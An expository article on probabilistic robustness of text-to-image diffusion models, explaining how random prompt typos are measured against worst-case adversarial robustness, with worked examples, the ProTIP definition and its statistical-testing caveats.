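# Probabilistic robustness of text-to-image diffusion models

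## Text-to-image diffusion models and what robustness means for them

A text-to-image diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, FLUX or Qwen-Image, turns random noise into an image step by step, guided by a written description called the prompt. People usually type their prompts by hand and make mistakes, so it matters how often a small mistake spoils the image. Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a small random change to the prompt leaves the model's output unchanged, by some stated criterion. Worst-case robustness, the older notion, concerns whether any harmful change exists, or how much damage the worst one does. *ProTIP* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) gave the first definition of probabilistic robustness for text-to-image models and a procedure for estimating it.

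Both notions come from work on classifiers, which return one label for each input. A text-to-image model returns a different picture for the same prompt whenever it starts from new noise, which is much of the reason its robustness is hard to define.

### From prompt to picture

Zhang and colleagues illustrate their method with the prompt "A white dog plays with a red ball on the green grass". Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in 2022 and one of the models they tested, has a text encoder, a denoising network and a decoder. *oboro* (Mizutani, Matano and colleagues, 2025), a technical report on a Japanese image model, describes these three parts as typical of the field.

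A tokenizer first splits the prompt into words and word fragments from a fixed vocabulary, called tokens, and replaces each with an ID number. The text encoder then turns the IDs into a sequence of vectors, called the embedding. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the embedding always has 77 positions with 768 numbers in each, and padding fills the positions that a short prompt leaves empty. The later stages of the model receive the prompt only as these vectors.

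The image starts out as noise. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels holds 786,432 colour values, too many to process cheaply, so the model works on a compressed version, the latent, which is a 64 × 64 × 4 grid of 16,384 numbers. The program fills this grid with random numbers from a normal distribution. The denoising network then cleans it up. During training, a fixed procedure added a little noise to real images, again and again, until nothing recognisable remained, and the network learned to undo those additions one at a time. In use, it takes the current latent x_t, the step number t and the prompt's embedding, and predicts the noise to remove. Zhang and colleagues write each step as a draw from a normal distribution,

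p(x_{t−1} | x_t) = N(μ(x_t, t), Σ(x_t, t)),

where the network supplies the mean μ and the variance Σ. In a text-guided model both also depend on the embedding, and that is how the words "white dog" get a say in every step. Calvin University's *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive*, a teaching notebook, uses 30 steps. After the last one, the decoder expands the latent into a full-size image, with luck one that contains a white dog, a red ball and some grass.

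According to *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), most leading newer systems use a transformer as the denoising network, where Stable Diffusion 1.5 used a convolutional one, and train it by flow matching, a related way of learning the path from noise to image. The fastest version of FLUX.1 needs only one to four steps. These changes matter less for robustness than one might expect, because the text still enters through an encoder and the image still begins as noise.

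### Text encoders and what a typo does to them

The encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5 is the text half of CLIP, a pair of networks that map texts and images into one shared space. Training on 400 million captioned images increased the cosine similarity between each image and its own caption, relative to mismatched pairs. (The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so it equals 1 when they point the same way.) As a result, the text "a photo of a dog" and a photo of a dog are close together in that space. The two halves together can also score how well a generated image fits a text, and *ProTIP* uses such scores to tell whether a changed prompt has changed the images.

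Later models supplemented or replaced CLIP, first with T5, a Google language model that handles syntax and spelling better, and more recently with general-purpose language models.

| Model | Text encoder |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CLIP |
| Stable Diffusion XL | two CLIP encoders |
| Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 | two CLIP encoders and T5-XXL |
| FLUX.1 | CLIP and T5-XXL |
| Lumina-Image 2.0 | Gemma-2-2B |
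| Qwen-Image | Qwen2.5-VL |
| FLUX.2 Klein | Qwen3 |
| i1 | T5Gemma-2B |

The field has not settled on a best text encoder. Zeng and colleagues compared encoders under the same set-up for their 2026 model i1, and T5Gemma, a descendant of T5, beat both a modern CLIP and the general-purpose language models.

All of these encoders receive text as tokens, each identified by a number that doesn't reflect its spelling. "Dog" is almost certainly a single token in any English vocabulary. "Daog", one of the misspellings in *ProTIP*, almost certainly is not, so the tokenizer splits it into fragments. One extra letter therefore replaces one arbitrary number with two or three others, whereas a slightly darker pixel changes an image network's input only slightly. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) gives an example from language models, in which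 "young" is one token but "youneg" becomes "you" and "neg". According to *TokSuite* (2025), tokenizers that keep whole words together tend to be affected more by such noise than those with smaller units, because a single wrong character can break a familiar word into an unfamiliar combination. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026) points out that typos are common in what users write.

Splitting a word into fragments does no harm in itself. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that T5's tokenizer splits about 32% of the words in a standard collection of image captions. It can split "cube" into "cu" and "be", for instance, and image models still draw cubes. Splitting presumably causes problems when the combination of fragments was rare in the encoder's training text.

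That paper's main experiment suggests why this would matter so much. The researchers replaced each word's embedding with an average over unrelated sentences that had the same word in the same position, which removed everything the encoder had computed about the prompt as a whole. Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 Schnell and FLUX.2 Klein still produced images about as good as before. These models commonly needed the encoder to merge neighbouring tokens into words and to convey word order. If that is right, a typo interferes with one of the few things the image model uses from the encoder. Better encoders have not removed the problem. Spingarn and colleagues left misspelled prompts and rare words out of one benchmark because the three models often failed on them even with intact embeddings.

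How much a typo changes the embedding varies a good deal. In *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, Tran and Rossetto (2025) used CLIP models to search about a million video frames with 190 text queries, and compared the rankings before and after small edits to the queries. Changing the letter case made no difference to most of the models, because they convert all text to one case internally. An image model with such an encoder cannot respond differently to "A White Dog" and "a white dog". Adding a full stop to the end of a query did change the rankings. Typos and other surface edits changed them less than synonyms or paraphrases did. The study tested search, not image generation, but it gives little reason to expect every typo to cause a serious failure.

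### One prompt, many images

The starting noise comes from a random number generator, and an integer called the seed determines which numbers it produces. The Calvin University notebook sets the seed to 32. Changing it to 33 produces different noise, and so a different picture from the same prompt. The dog may face the other way, or have the ball in its mouth. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on removing unwanted concepts from image models, therefore treats the output as a random sample, with noise that does not depend on the prompt.

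Zhang and colleagues describe the model as a function f: X → D(Y), which takes a text x and returns a probability distribution over images, Pr(Y | X = x), rather than a single image. Nobody can write down this output distribution explicitly. One can only draw images from it, and each draw requires a full run of the denoising process.

For this reason, a single before-and-after pair of images is weak evidence. Suppose the correctly spelled dog prompt produces an image without a ball in 10% of runs, and a misspelled version does so in 30%, so the typo triples the failure rate. Someone who generates one image from each prompt will see a ball before and no ball after only 27% of the time (0.9 × 0.3). If the typo had no effect, the same result would still occur 9% of the time (0.9 × 0.1).

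One remedy is to give both prompts the same seed, so that both start from identical noise. This removes one source of variation, but the result applies only to that one pattern of noise. Even the same prompt and seed can produce different images. *Reproducible by Seed?* (Conde, Qi and colleagues, November 2026) used the same prompts and seeds to compare images that six models generated one at a time with images they generated in batches, where the graphics processor handles several prompts together. For Stable Diffusion XL in bf16, a common 16-bit number format, all 2,504 batched images differed from their single counterparts, with an average structural similarity of 0.876 on a scale where 1 means identical.

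How much the batch size affects the images depends on numerical precision. The diffusion model HiDream-O1 gave bit-identical images at every batch size in bf16 and in the 8-bit format int8, but in fp8, another 8-bit format, its average similarity fell to 0.686. Changing the graphics processor can also alter the images. Exact reruns of the same job matched bit for bit, so the differences are not random. Rounding is the likely cause. A computer rounds as it adds, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, which depends on the shape of the batch.

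Most of the altered images were different but equally valid, although Qwen-Image drew a scoreboard correctly when the image was generated singly and got the digits wrong in a batch. Anyone who generates images singly for the original prompts and in batches for the misspelled ones will attribute some differences caused by the hardware to the typos. A comparison between two large samples should be less affected, because an equally valid picture is in effect another draw from much the same distribution. This is an inference, since Conde and colleagues compared pairs of images and did not test whether the whole distribution changes.

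### Perturbations and adversarial examples

For a classifier, the basic vocabulary of robustness has exact definitions. Take a network f that assigns each photograph x a label f(x), such as "dog". A perturbation is a small change to x that should leave its meaning intact, for instance faint noise on the pixels. The norm ball makes "small" precise. It is the set B(x, γ) of all inputs x′ that lie within a distance γ of x:

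‖x′ − x‖ ≤ γ.

*Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025), for example, lets each pixel value change by at most 2/255, or two steps on the usual 256-level brightness scale. An adversarial example is an x′ inside the ball for which f(x′) ≠ f(x). The definition does not require an attacker, despite the name, and Zhang and colleagues include sensor noise and honest human error among the causes.

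Both halves of this definition must change to fit a text-to-image model. On the input side, text has no equivalent of a slightly darker pixel. The closest thing to a radius is edit distance, the number of single characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into another. But even a one-letter edit can change the meaning, as when "a red ball" becomes "a red bell", and a model that then draws a bell has followed the prompt. In their image-generation tests, Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore exclude any edit that creates a new English word. Zhang and colleagues instead accept a changed prompt only if its CLIP text embedding is close enough to that of the original.

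On the output side there is no label to compare. The condition f(x′) ≠ f(x) turns into

Pr(Y | X = x′) ≠ Pr(Y | X = x),

a difference between two distributions that nobody can observe in full. With a classifier, one run on each input settles the matter. With an image model it takes a set of images from each prompt and a statistical test, and the answer can be wrong. "A white daog plays with a red ball" counts as an adversarial example if it shifts the whole spread of pictures. One bad picture is not enough.

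How a changed prompt was produced is a separate question from whether it does harm. *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks* (2023) describes a greedy search through typos, look-alike characters and sound-alike spellings for prompts that serve an attacker's objective. Its typo rules can produce "A rde ball on green grass under a blue skky", which looks like careless typing, but the search selects typos for their effect. With a stochastic perturbation, the tester instead fixes a rule in advance, such as putting a random letter in a random place, and accepts whatever the rule produces.

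The attack that Abad Rocamora and colleagues use in training shows how close the two procedures can be. It tries ρ random positions in the text and keeps the one that pushes the embedding furthest from the original, then does the same with ρ random characters at that position. With ρ = 50 this is a search, but with ρ = 1 each step has only one candidate, so the attack makes a random typo.

The choice of procedure can change how robust a model looks. The dog prompt has 41 letters, so there are 41 × 25 = 1,025 ways to replace one letter with another. Suppose five of them ruin the picture. An exhaustive search will always find one of the five. A random one-letter typo will ruin the picture about 0.5% of the time if all replacements are equally likely.

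## Four questions about robustness and what each can answer

Whether five harmful typos out of 1,025 count as a serious defect depends on what one wants to know about the model. In *ProTIP*, Zhang and colleagues list four questions that robustness researchers commonly ask: whether an adversarial example exists near the input, how far away the nearest one is, which nearby perturbation does the most damage, and how probable a failure is if the perturbation is random. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, classes the first three as worst-case questions because each depends on a single extreme input. Work on image generators has mostly addressed worst-case questions. Most of the robustness studies that Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in their survey, *Trustworthy Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, were attacks designed to expose failures.

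### The questions stated for a classifier

With f, x and the norm ball B(x, γ) as before, the existence question is whether

f(x′) ≠ f(x) for some x′ in B(x, γ).

Anyone can verify a yes by running f on the harmful input, but a no is much harder to establish. Checking every neighbour is infeasible for images, since even a small greyscale picture of a handwritten digit can have more than 10²⁰⁰ of them. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, distinguish exact methods, which always settle the question, from conservative ones, which either prove that no adversarial example exists or give no answer, sometimes even when the input is safe. An attack, meaning a search for a harmful input, can only prove a yes. Mu and Lim (2025) point out in *Get Global Guarantees* that a failed attack leaves the question open, so the share of inputs that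 survive an attack is only an upper bound on the share that are robust.

The distance question has a number as its answer, the safe radius:

r* = sup { r : f(x′) = f(x) for all x′ in B(x, r) }.

If r* is 0.5, no perturbation smaller than 0.5 changes the label, but the user knows very little about larger ones. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) object in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* that the radius gives little information about how common adversarial examples are. Failures just beyond r* might fill half the neighbourhood or only a tiny part of it.

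For the question about damage, one needs a loss function L, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label y. A common choice is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to y. The worst perturbation is then

δ* = arg max L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ γ.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) state worst-case robustness in this form in *PRBench*, a benchmark of image classifiers. Attacks approximate δ* by gradient ascent on the loss. They can get stuck at a local maximum below the global one, so the damage they find is a lower bound on the worst case. If y keeps more than half of the probability even at δ*, no adversarial example exists in the ball.

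The probabilistic question needs one more ingredient, a distribution Pr over the perturbed inputs. For a classifier, *ProTIP* defines

R(x, γ) = ∫ I{f(x′) = f(x)} Pr(x′) dx′, taken over B(x, γ),

where the indicator I equals 1 if the label stays the same and 0 if it changes. An R of 0.98 means that, in the long run, 98% of perturbations drawn from Pr leave the label alone. Webb and colleagues introduced the measure in the form 1 − R, the probability of a violation.

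An R of exactly 1 almost answers the existence question, but in a continuous space, adversarial examples can still lie on a set so thin that a random draw has zero probability of landing there. This cannot happen with typos if every typo has a nonzero chance of being drawn. For example, if a random typo replaces one letter of the dog prompt and all 1,025 replacements are possible, R equals 1 exactly when none of them is harmful. If they are equally likely and just one is harmful, R is 1,024/1,025, or about 0.999.

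The definitions also differ in what they compare the new output with. *PRBench* uses the correct label and counts only inputs that the model originally classified correctly, because it does not consider a consistently wrong answer robust. *ProTIP* can compare only with images generated from the original prompt, so a model that never draws the red ball, with or without a typo, can score very well.

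### Two models that only the probability separates

Suppose two image models receive the dog prompt with one random typo, and assume for now that the tester knows exactly which typos cause failures. Model A fails on 1 in 1,000 typos and model B on 300 in 1,000. For both models, the worst typo makes the dog disappear.

| Question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Does a harmful typo exist? | yes | yes |
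| How many edits are always safe? | 0 | 0 |
| What is the worst damage? | no dog | no dog |
| How probable is an unchanged output? | 0.999 | 0.700 |

The safe distance is zero for both models, even though they are not equally robust. Edits come in whole numbers, so one harmful single-letter typo is enough to reduce the distance to zero, and further harmful typos don't change it. Yet out of 10,000 people who mistype this prompt, about 10 would get a spoiled result from model A and about 3,000 from model B.

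Real classifiers can also have the same score under attack but differ under random noise. For *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues trained the same network, a ResNet-18, in several ways on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. These included ordinary training and training on images with random noise added. Both of these versions scored 0% under AutoAttack, a strong set of attacks. Under uniform random noise, with each pixel value shifted by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the ordinary version kept the right label 61.65% of the time and the noise-trained one 82.32%.

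There are also pairs of models that the probability cannot separate. Imagine a model C that fails on 1 typo in 1,000, like model A, but whose failures are slightly misshapen balls. Its R is the same 0.999. The indicator records that the output changed and throws away how badly, which is exactly what the maximum loss keeps. (Measures that weigh the worst few per cent of perturbations fall somewhere in between.)

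### Scale and tolerable risk

Webb and colleagues gave two further reasons for preferring a probability. The first is that proving no adversarial example exists is difficult for large networks. The problem is NP-hard, so the computing time probably grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the network. In 2018, such proofs were not practical for the networks in ordinary use.

Verification tools still don't scale to current image generators. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe verification as an open problem "despite significant efforts over the last years". Most networks in the competition's benchmarks have fewer than a few million parameters, and the largest has 138 million. The vision transformers have two or three layers and between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, because that benchmark's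 organisers had to shrink them to make the task manageable. The denoising network of Stable Diffusion 1.5 has about 860 million parameters and runs dozens of times for each picture.

One of the benchmarks does contain image generators. They produce road scenes of at most 64 by 64 pixels from five input numbers, one for the distance to a vehicle and four for random variation. The task is to prove that the vehicle appears at about the requested distance. So a generator can in principle be verified by treating the noise as another input, but Stable Diffusion's latent has 16,384 numbers, far more than the five used here.

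The scale argument has two limits. It applies to proofs but not to attacks, since an attack needs only the ability to run the model. And for typos, the set of possible inputs is finite and can be small enough to test in full. At ten images per prompt, a tester could try all 1,025 single-letter replacements with 10,250 images, which is tedious but feasible. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since two replacements at once give 512,500 prompts and three give about 167 million. Even for one typo, testing every prompt cannot reliably show that no adversarial example exists. If the statistical test for a changed output gives a false alarm in 5% of harmless cases, 1,025 harmless typos will produce about 51 apparent adversarial examples.

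Random sampling struggles when failures are rare, rather than when the network is large. Webb and colleagues tested it on a tiny network that predicts whether two cars will collide, for which exact methods could provide the correct answers. Of 500 properties, 172 had a counterexample, but ten billion random samples per property found none for 8 of those 172.

Their own method, adaptive multi-level splitting, found a counterexample for all of them. It draws a batch of random inputs, keeps the tenth closest to failing, copies and shuffles these to refill the batch, and repeats. Each round multiplies the estimated probability of failure by 0.1, so a one-in-a-million event takes about six rounds instead of millions of samples. A typical run took 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling. But the method needs a graded score of how close each input is to failing, which for an image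 model would require generating a set of pictures for every input in every round.

The second reason is that perfection is seldom required. Webb and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies objects in front of a self-driving car. Nobody is likely to train one that no perturbation can fool, so to decide whether the car is safe to sell, the manufacturer needs evidence that the probability of failure is below a tolerable level. Safety engineering already works this way. Zhao cites IEC 61508, a standard for safety-related electronic systems, and the principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. For equipment that operates only when needed, such as the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear plant, engineers state the probability of failure per demand. A mistyped prompt can be treated as a demand, and 1 − R is the probability that the model fails on it. *Algorithms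 for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) adds that aiming for robustness to most perturbations reduces a model's ordinary accuracy less than aiming for robustness to all of them.

The argument is convincing for everyday image generation, where a failure usually just means trying again. But it depends on knowing how perturbations arise in use. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, object that testers rarely know this and tend to assume a convenient distribution. That choice can change the score substantially. In *PRBench*, the ordinary ResNet-18 that scored 61.65% under uniform noise scored 44.2% under Gaussian noise at the same nominal radius of 0.1. Mu and Lim complain that the tolerance level is another parameter that has to be justified. Standards offer little help with that for everyday images, and where they do set thresholds, these apply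 to whole systems. Zhao stresses that safety is a property of the whole system, including its backups and human oversight, and not of the model alone.

### Attackers and retries

All of this assumes that the perturbation is random. A low probability of failure offers no protection against an attacker who chooses the perturbation deliberately. The noise-trained ResNet-18 kept the right label under 99.12% of random perturbations of size 0.03, but AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 0%. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that, against an effective adversary, the distance to the nearest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are, and that their method may miss the counterexamples that matter.

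Wang and colleagues show that, for any perturbation distribution within the ball, the worst-case score is at most the probabilistic score. The lowest probabilistic score over all possible distributions equals the worst-case score, because a distribution can put all its weight on a single harmful input. An attacker who knows which typo works is in effect choosing that distribution, so Model A's score drops from 0.999 for random typos to 0.

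An attacker need not even be clever. If each try fails independently with probability p, the probability of at least one failure in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.001, a thousand random typos have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure, and three thousand have a 95% chance. Against model B, ten tries have a 97% chance. The same arithmetic applies when a thousand people independently mistype the prompt, with no attacker involved. An operator who can tolerate occasional failures can use p, but one who cannot tolerate any needs to answer the existence question.

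### From errors in noise to the nearest error

For images, the random error rate also says something about the worst case. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start with a classifier whose decision boundary is flat, so that all errors lie on the far side of a plane. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of an image. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the plane matters, and that part is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ. If the plane is at distance d, the error rate is μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Solving for d gives

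d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

With an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so for σ = 0.1 the nearest error is at distance 0.23. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a typical noisy copy is at distance σ√3072, or about 5.54, from the original. A model that is right 99% of the time at distance 5.54 therefore has an error more than 20 times closer. Reducing the error rate to one in a million only moves the nearest error to about 0.48, roughly twice as far away.

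Ford and colleagues found that most of their test images came close to the prediction for a flat boundary, even though neural networks do not have flat boundaries. In one case, noise with σ = 0.08 caused a panda to be classified as a miniature poodle 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. An error with a different label, indri, was only 0.024 away. One exception was a network for handwritten digits, whose training had made it more robust to small perturbations without improving its performance in noise.

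A related theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, needs no assumption about the boundary's shape. If a fraction μ < ½ of noisy images are errors, then half of all noisy images lie within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This distance is measured from the noisy images, not from the clean original. Ford and colleagues conclude that a model that still makes mistakes in random noise is not secure against attackers.

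None of this carries over directly to typos, because the formula relies on noise that spreads evenly in all directions of a continuous space, and text has no such space. Whether 1% or 30% of the 1,025 single-letter replacements are harmful, the nearest error is exactly one edit away. The formula could be applied to Gaussian noise added to the 59,136 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1.5's embedding, but most of the resulting vectors don't correspond to any prompt that someone could type.

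### Randomized smoothing

The same formula appears in a method that uses random noise to give a worst-case guarantee. Randomized smoothing, in the version of Cohen and colleagues, turns a classifier f into a new classifier g. To classify x, g adds Gaussian noise to it many times, runs f on each noisy copy and returns the most frequent label:

g(x) = arg max over c of P(f(x + ε) = c), with ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

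Suppose there are two classes and f returns class A for a share p > ½ of the noisy copies. An attacker who shifts x by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. How far can the share of A drop? Cohen and colleagues prove that the worst possible f has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, and for that f the share becomes

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ < σ Φ⁻¹(p), so no smaller shift can change the majority. With p = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, the certified radius is 0.23, the same number as before. For Ford and colleagues, it was the distance at which a flat classifier f has an error, whereas here it is a distance within which g's output cannot change.

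The guarantee covers only g. The original f may have adversarial examples much closer to x, but the majority outvotes them. Nobody can compute p exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate a lower bound from samples, and the certificate holds with a chosen level of confidence. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, one smoothed classifier was both correct and certified at radius 0.5 for 49% of test images. At radius 3, the best classifier achieved this for 12%.

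Zhao therefore places randomized smoothing under the safe-radius question, even though it uses random sampling. The sampling is part of how g computes its answer, and the certificate covers any perturbation δ within the radius, including an attacker's best choice. In a probabilistic measure, the perturbation itself is random. The certificate does not transfer directly to text-to-image models, because it requires a vote over labels and a perturbation that shifts the input through a continuous space.

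## Defining probabilistic robustness when the output is a distribution of images

The classifier version of probabilistic robustness is hard to apply to image models because, like randomized smoothing, it needs labels. Of the fifteen works Zhao lists that measure probabilistic robustness in some form, only *ProTIP* deals with text-to-image models. Its definition keeps the structure of the classifier version and replaces each part with a counterpart for prompts and images, though some replacements work better than others.

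### The definition term by term

For a classifier, the measure is an average. Zhao writes it as an expected value:

R(x, γ) = E[ I{f(x′) = f(x)} ], with x′ drawn from Pr(· | x) inside the ball ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ γ.

This is the integral from the previous section in another notation. For a text-to-image model, Zhang and colleagues define

The probabilistic robustness of a text-to-image model M at prompt x is R_M(x, γ) = Σ I{Pr(Y | X = x′) = Pr(Y | X = x)} Pr(x′), summed over all prompts x′ with s(T(x), T(x′)) ≥ γ. The indicator I is 1 when x′ produces the same distribution of images as x, and 0 otherwise. R_M is therefore the total probability of the prompts that are similar enough to x and leave its output distribution unchanged.

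Here T is CLIP's text encoder, s is a similarity score such as the cosine, and Pr(x′) is the probability that the random procedure generates x′ as the next prompt.

A sum replaces the integral because prompts are strings of characters, and each string can have its own probability. For a random one-letter replacement in the dog prompt, the sum has at most 1,025 terms.

A threshold on the similarity of the two text embeddings replaces the norm ball and is meant to keep only prompts that preserve the original meaning. A larger γ now admits fewer prompts, because γ is the smallest permitted similarity rather than the largest permitted distance. The later survey by Zhang and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *ProTIP*, uses a semantic distance instead, d(x, x′) ≤ γ, so a larger γ again admits more prompts.

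The biggest change is that the indicator now compares two output distributions instead of two labels. An image model has two sources of chance, the typo and the starting noise. Pr(Y | X = x′) already covers every possible starting noise, so the indicator is a fixed 0 or 1 for any particular typo, and only the choice of typo remains random. An R_M of 0.9 means that 90% of random typos leave the output distribution unchanged, not that 90% of the images are good. A typo that spoils one image in a hundred changes the distribution, so it counts as a failure just as much as a typo that spoils every image.

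The worst-case counterpart looks similar. The survey by Zhang and colleagues defines it as

max D(Pr(Y | X = x) ‖ Pr(Y | X = x′)) over all x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ γ,

where D is some measure of how far apart two distributions are. A maximum has replaced the weighted sum, and a graded distance has replaced the yes-or-no indicator.

### A prompt with five possible typos

Suppose the random procedure can turn the dog prompt into only five other prompts, with the probabilities below. Four of the misspellings come from *ProTIP*, and the numbers and outcomes are invented.

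| Changed word | Probability | Similar enough? | Output distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| white → whote | 0.30 | yes | unchanged |
| dog → daog | 0.25 | yes | unchanged |
| grass → garss | 0.20 | yes | changed |
| ball → bll | 0.15 | yes | unchanged |
| ball → bell | 0.10 | no | changed |

The similarity threshold removes "bell", a typo that changes the meaning of the prompt. Applied as written, the formula gives the total weight of the remaining harmless typos, 0.30 + 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.70.

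But 0.70 is too low. The four remaining typos have a total weight of only 0.90, so even a perfect model would score 0.90. To get a probability, one has to divide by the weight that is left:

R_M = Σ I(x′) Pr(x′) / Σ Pr(x′) = 0.70 / 0.90 ≈ 0.78,

with both sums over the prompts that pass the threshold. The result is a conditional probability: the chance that a typo is harmless, given that it preserves the meaning. Zhang and colleagues describe the measure in much the same way in words. Their formula matches the description only if Pr(x′) already means the probability among accepted prompts.

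In an experiment, the division happens automatically. Of 1,000 randomly generated prompts, the tester discards about 100 that contain "bell". About 700 of the remaining 900 are harmless, which again gives 0.78. Omitting the division matters when calculating the score from the formula. The experiments in *ProTIP* require a score of 0.8, and without the division no model could reach it once the threshold had removed more than 20% of the weight.

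The classifier formula has the same weakness, and the effect can be extreme. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 typically moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 5.54. With a ball of radius 1, almost all of the noise's probability would lie outside the ball, so the integral would be close to zero for every classifier. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring a perturbation distribution that puts no probability outside the permitted region.

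The toy prompt also shows why calling the measure a "proportion" can be slightly misleading. Three of the four valid typos are harmless, a proportion of 0.75, but R_M is 0.78 because likelier typos count for more. A more serious problem is confusion about which proportion is meant. In one passage, Zhang and colleagues call R_M the proportion of adversarial examples, which would be 0.22 for the toy prompt. However, their formula gives the share of harmless perturbations, and their experiments treat a high value as good. Zhao correctly describes the measure as a proportion of non-adversarial examples, then in the next sentence restates the question as one about the proportion of adversarial examples. The slip is harmless for readers who have the formula at hand, but others might take a score of 0.95 to mean that nearly every typo breaks the model.

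### Exact equality almost never holds

The table assumed that three of the typos leave the output distribution exactly unchanged. This would be very surprising with a real model, because a misspelled word normally changes the embedding, and the denoising network then works with slightly different numbers at every step.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that two different prompts practically never produce the same embedding in a language model. The embedding here is the internal state at the last token of a transformer that reads text from left to right. For two given prompts, the squared distance between these states is a real-analytic (very smooth) function of the network's parameters. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw has no chance of landing in. The distance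 is not zero everywhere, because one can construct parameters that separate the two prompts. Random initial parameters therefore separate them with probability one, and the proof shows that training by gradient descent does not undo this. Billions of comparisons on six language models found no two prompts with the same state.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the result from internal states to a language model's output probabilities. Neither result covers image models, but the CLIP encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5 is also a transformer that processes text from left to right, so similar reasoning should apply to its embeddings.

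Rounding colour values to whole brightness levels doesn't make the pictures identical either. If a typo shifts every value by a thousandth of a level before rounding, about one value in a thousand will cross a rounding boundary. In a 512 by 512 picture, that changes roughly 786 of the 786,432 values, a difference nobody could see.

The two output distributions are, however, exactly equal if only the letter case has changed and the encoder ignores case, or if the typo comes so late in a long prompt that the program cuts it off before encoding. Nikolaou and colleagues add that a match can also result from deliberately giving two tokens the same vector or from storing a network's numbers at very low precision.

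Read literally, then, R_M is the total weight of the perturbations that disappear before the encoder processes them. This weight is zero in the toy example. For ordinary letter typos, it is close to zero for nearly every prompt, however good or bad the model is. R_M is therefore useless for comparing models on such typos, because it gives them all nearly the same score.

It would also be the wrong thing to measure. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of two answers to a medical question, "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy". Changing the prompt could make one more likely than the other, which would change the output distribution but not the advice.

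### What "unchanged" means in practice

Nobody computes the indicator literally. *ProTIP* runs a statistical test on a limited number of images and sets the indicator to 1 when the test does not find that the images from the misspelled prompt fit the original text worse. "Unchanged" therefore means "no change detected with this many images". Rauba and colleagues, who test the same hypothesis of equal output distributions for language models, warn that a negative result does not show that the distributions are identical.

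This rescues the measure from being zero everywhere, but it makes the score depend on the number of images. Suppose a typo lowers the average score by a tenth of a standard deviation. With n images from each prompt and a one-sided test at the 5% level, the chance of detecting the shift is approximately

Φ(0.1 √(n/2) − 1.645).

| Images from each prompt | Chance of detecting the shift |
|---|---|
| 60 | 14% |
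| 1,000 | 72% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% |

The same typo usually counts as harmless with 60 images and almost always as an adversarial example with 10,000. In most statistical work, a larger sample brings an estimate closer to the quantity people want to know, but here it brings the score closer to its literal value, which is about zero. Testers therefore have an incentive to generate fewer images, because doing so tends to make a model look more robust. Scores are comparable only if they come from the same test with the same number of images.

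In fairness, the dependence is less arbitrary than it sounds if the tester chooses the number of images with a particular shift in mind. The test in *ProTIP* is designed to find a drop of half a standard deviation most of the time, so in effect this is roughly the size of change that counts. It would be cleaner to put the tolerance into the definition. One could take the distance D from the worst-case version and define

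R_τ(x) = Pr( D(Pr(Y | X = x), Pr(Y | X = x′)) ≤ τ ),

where x′ is a random valid perturbation and τ is the largest change that still counts as unimportant. With τ = 0 this is the literal definition again. With a positive τ, additional images would lead to a stable answer instead of pushing the score towards zero.

Zhang and colleagues considered distances between distributions, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but rejected them because a distance is not a test of whether two distributions differ. This objection is fair if the question is whether they differ at all, but it is weaker when the definition allows a tolerance τ, because one can also test whether a distance D exceeds τ. The main difficulty is choosing and justifying D and τ, since images have no obvious unit of change.

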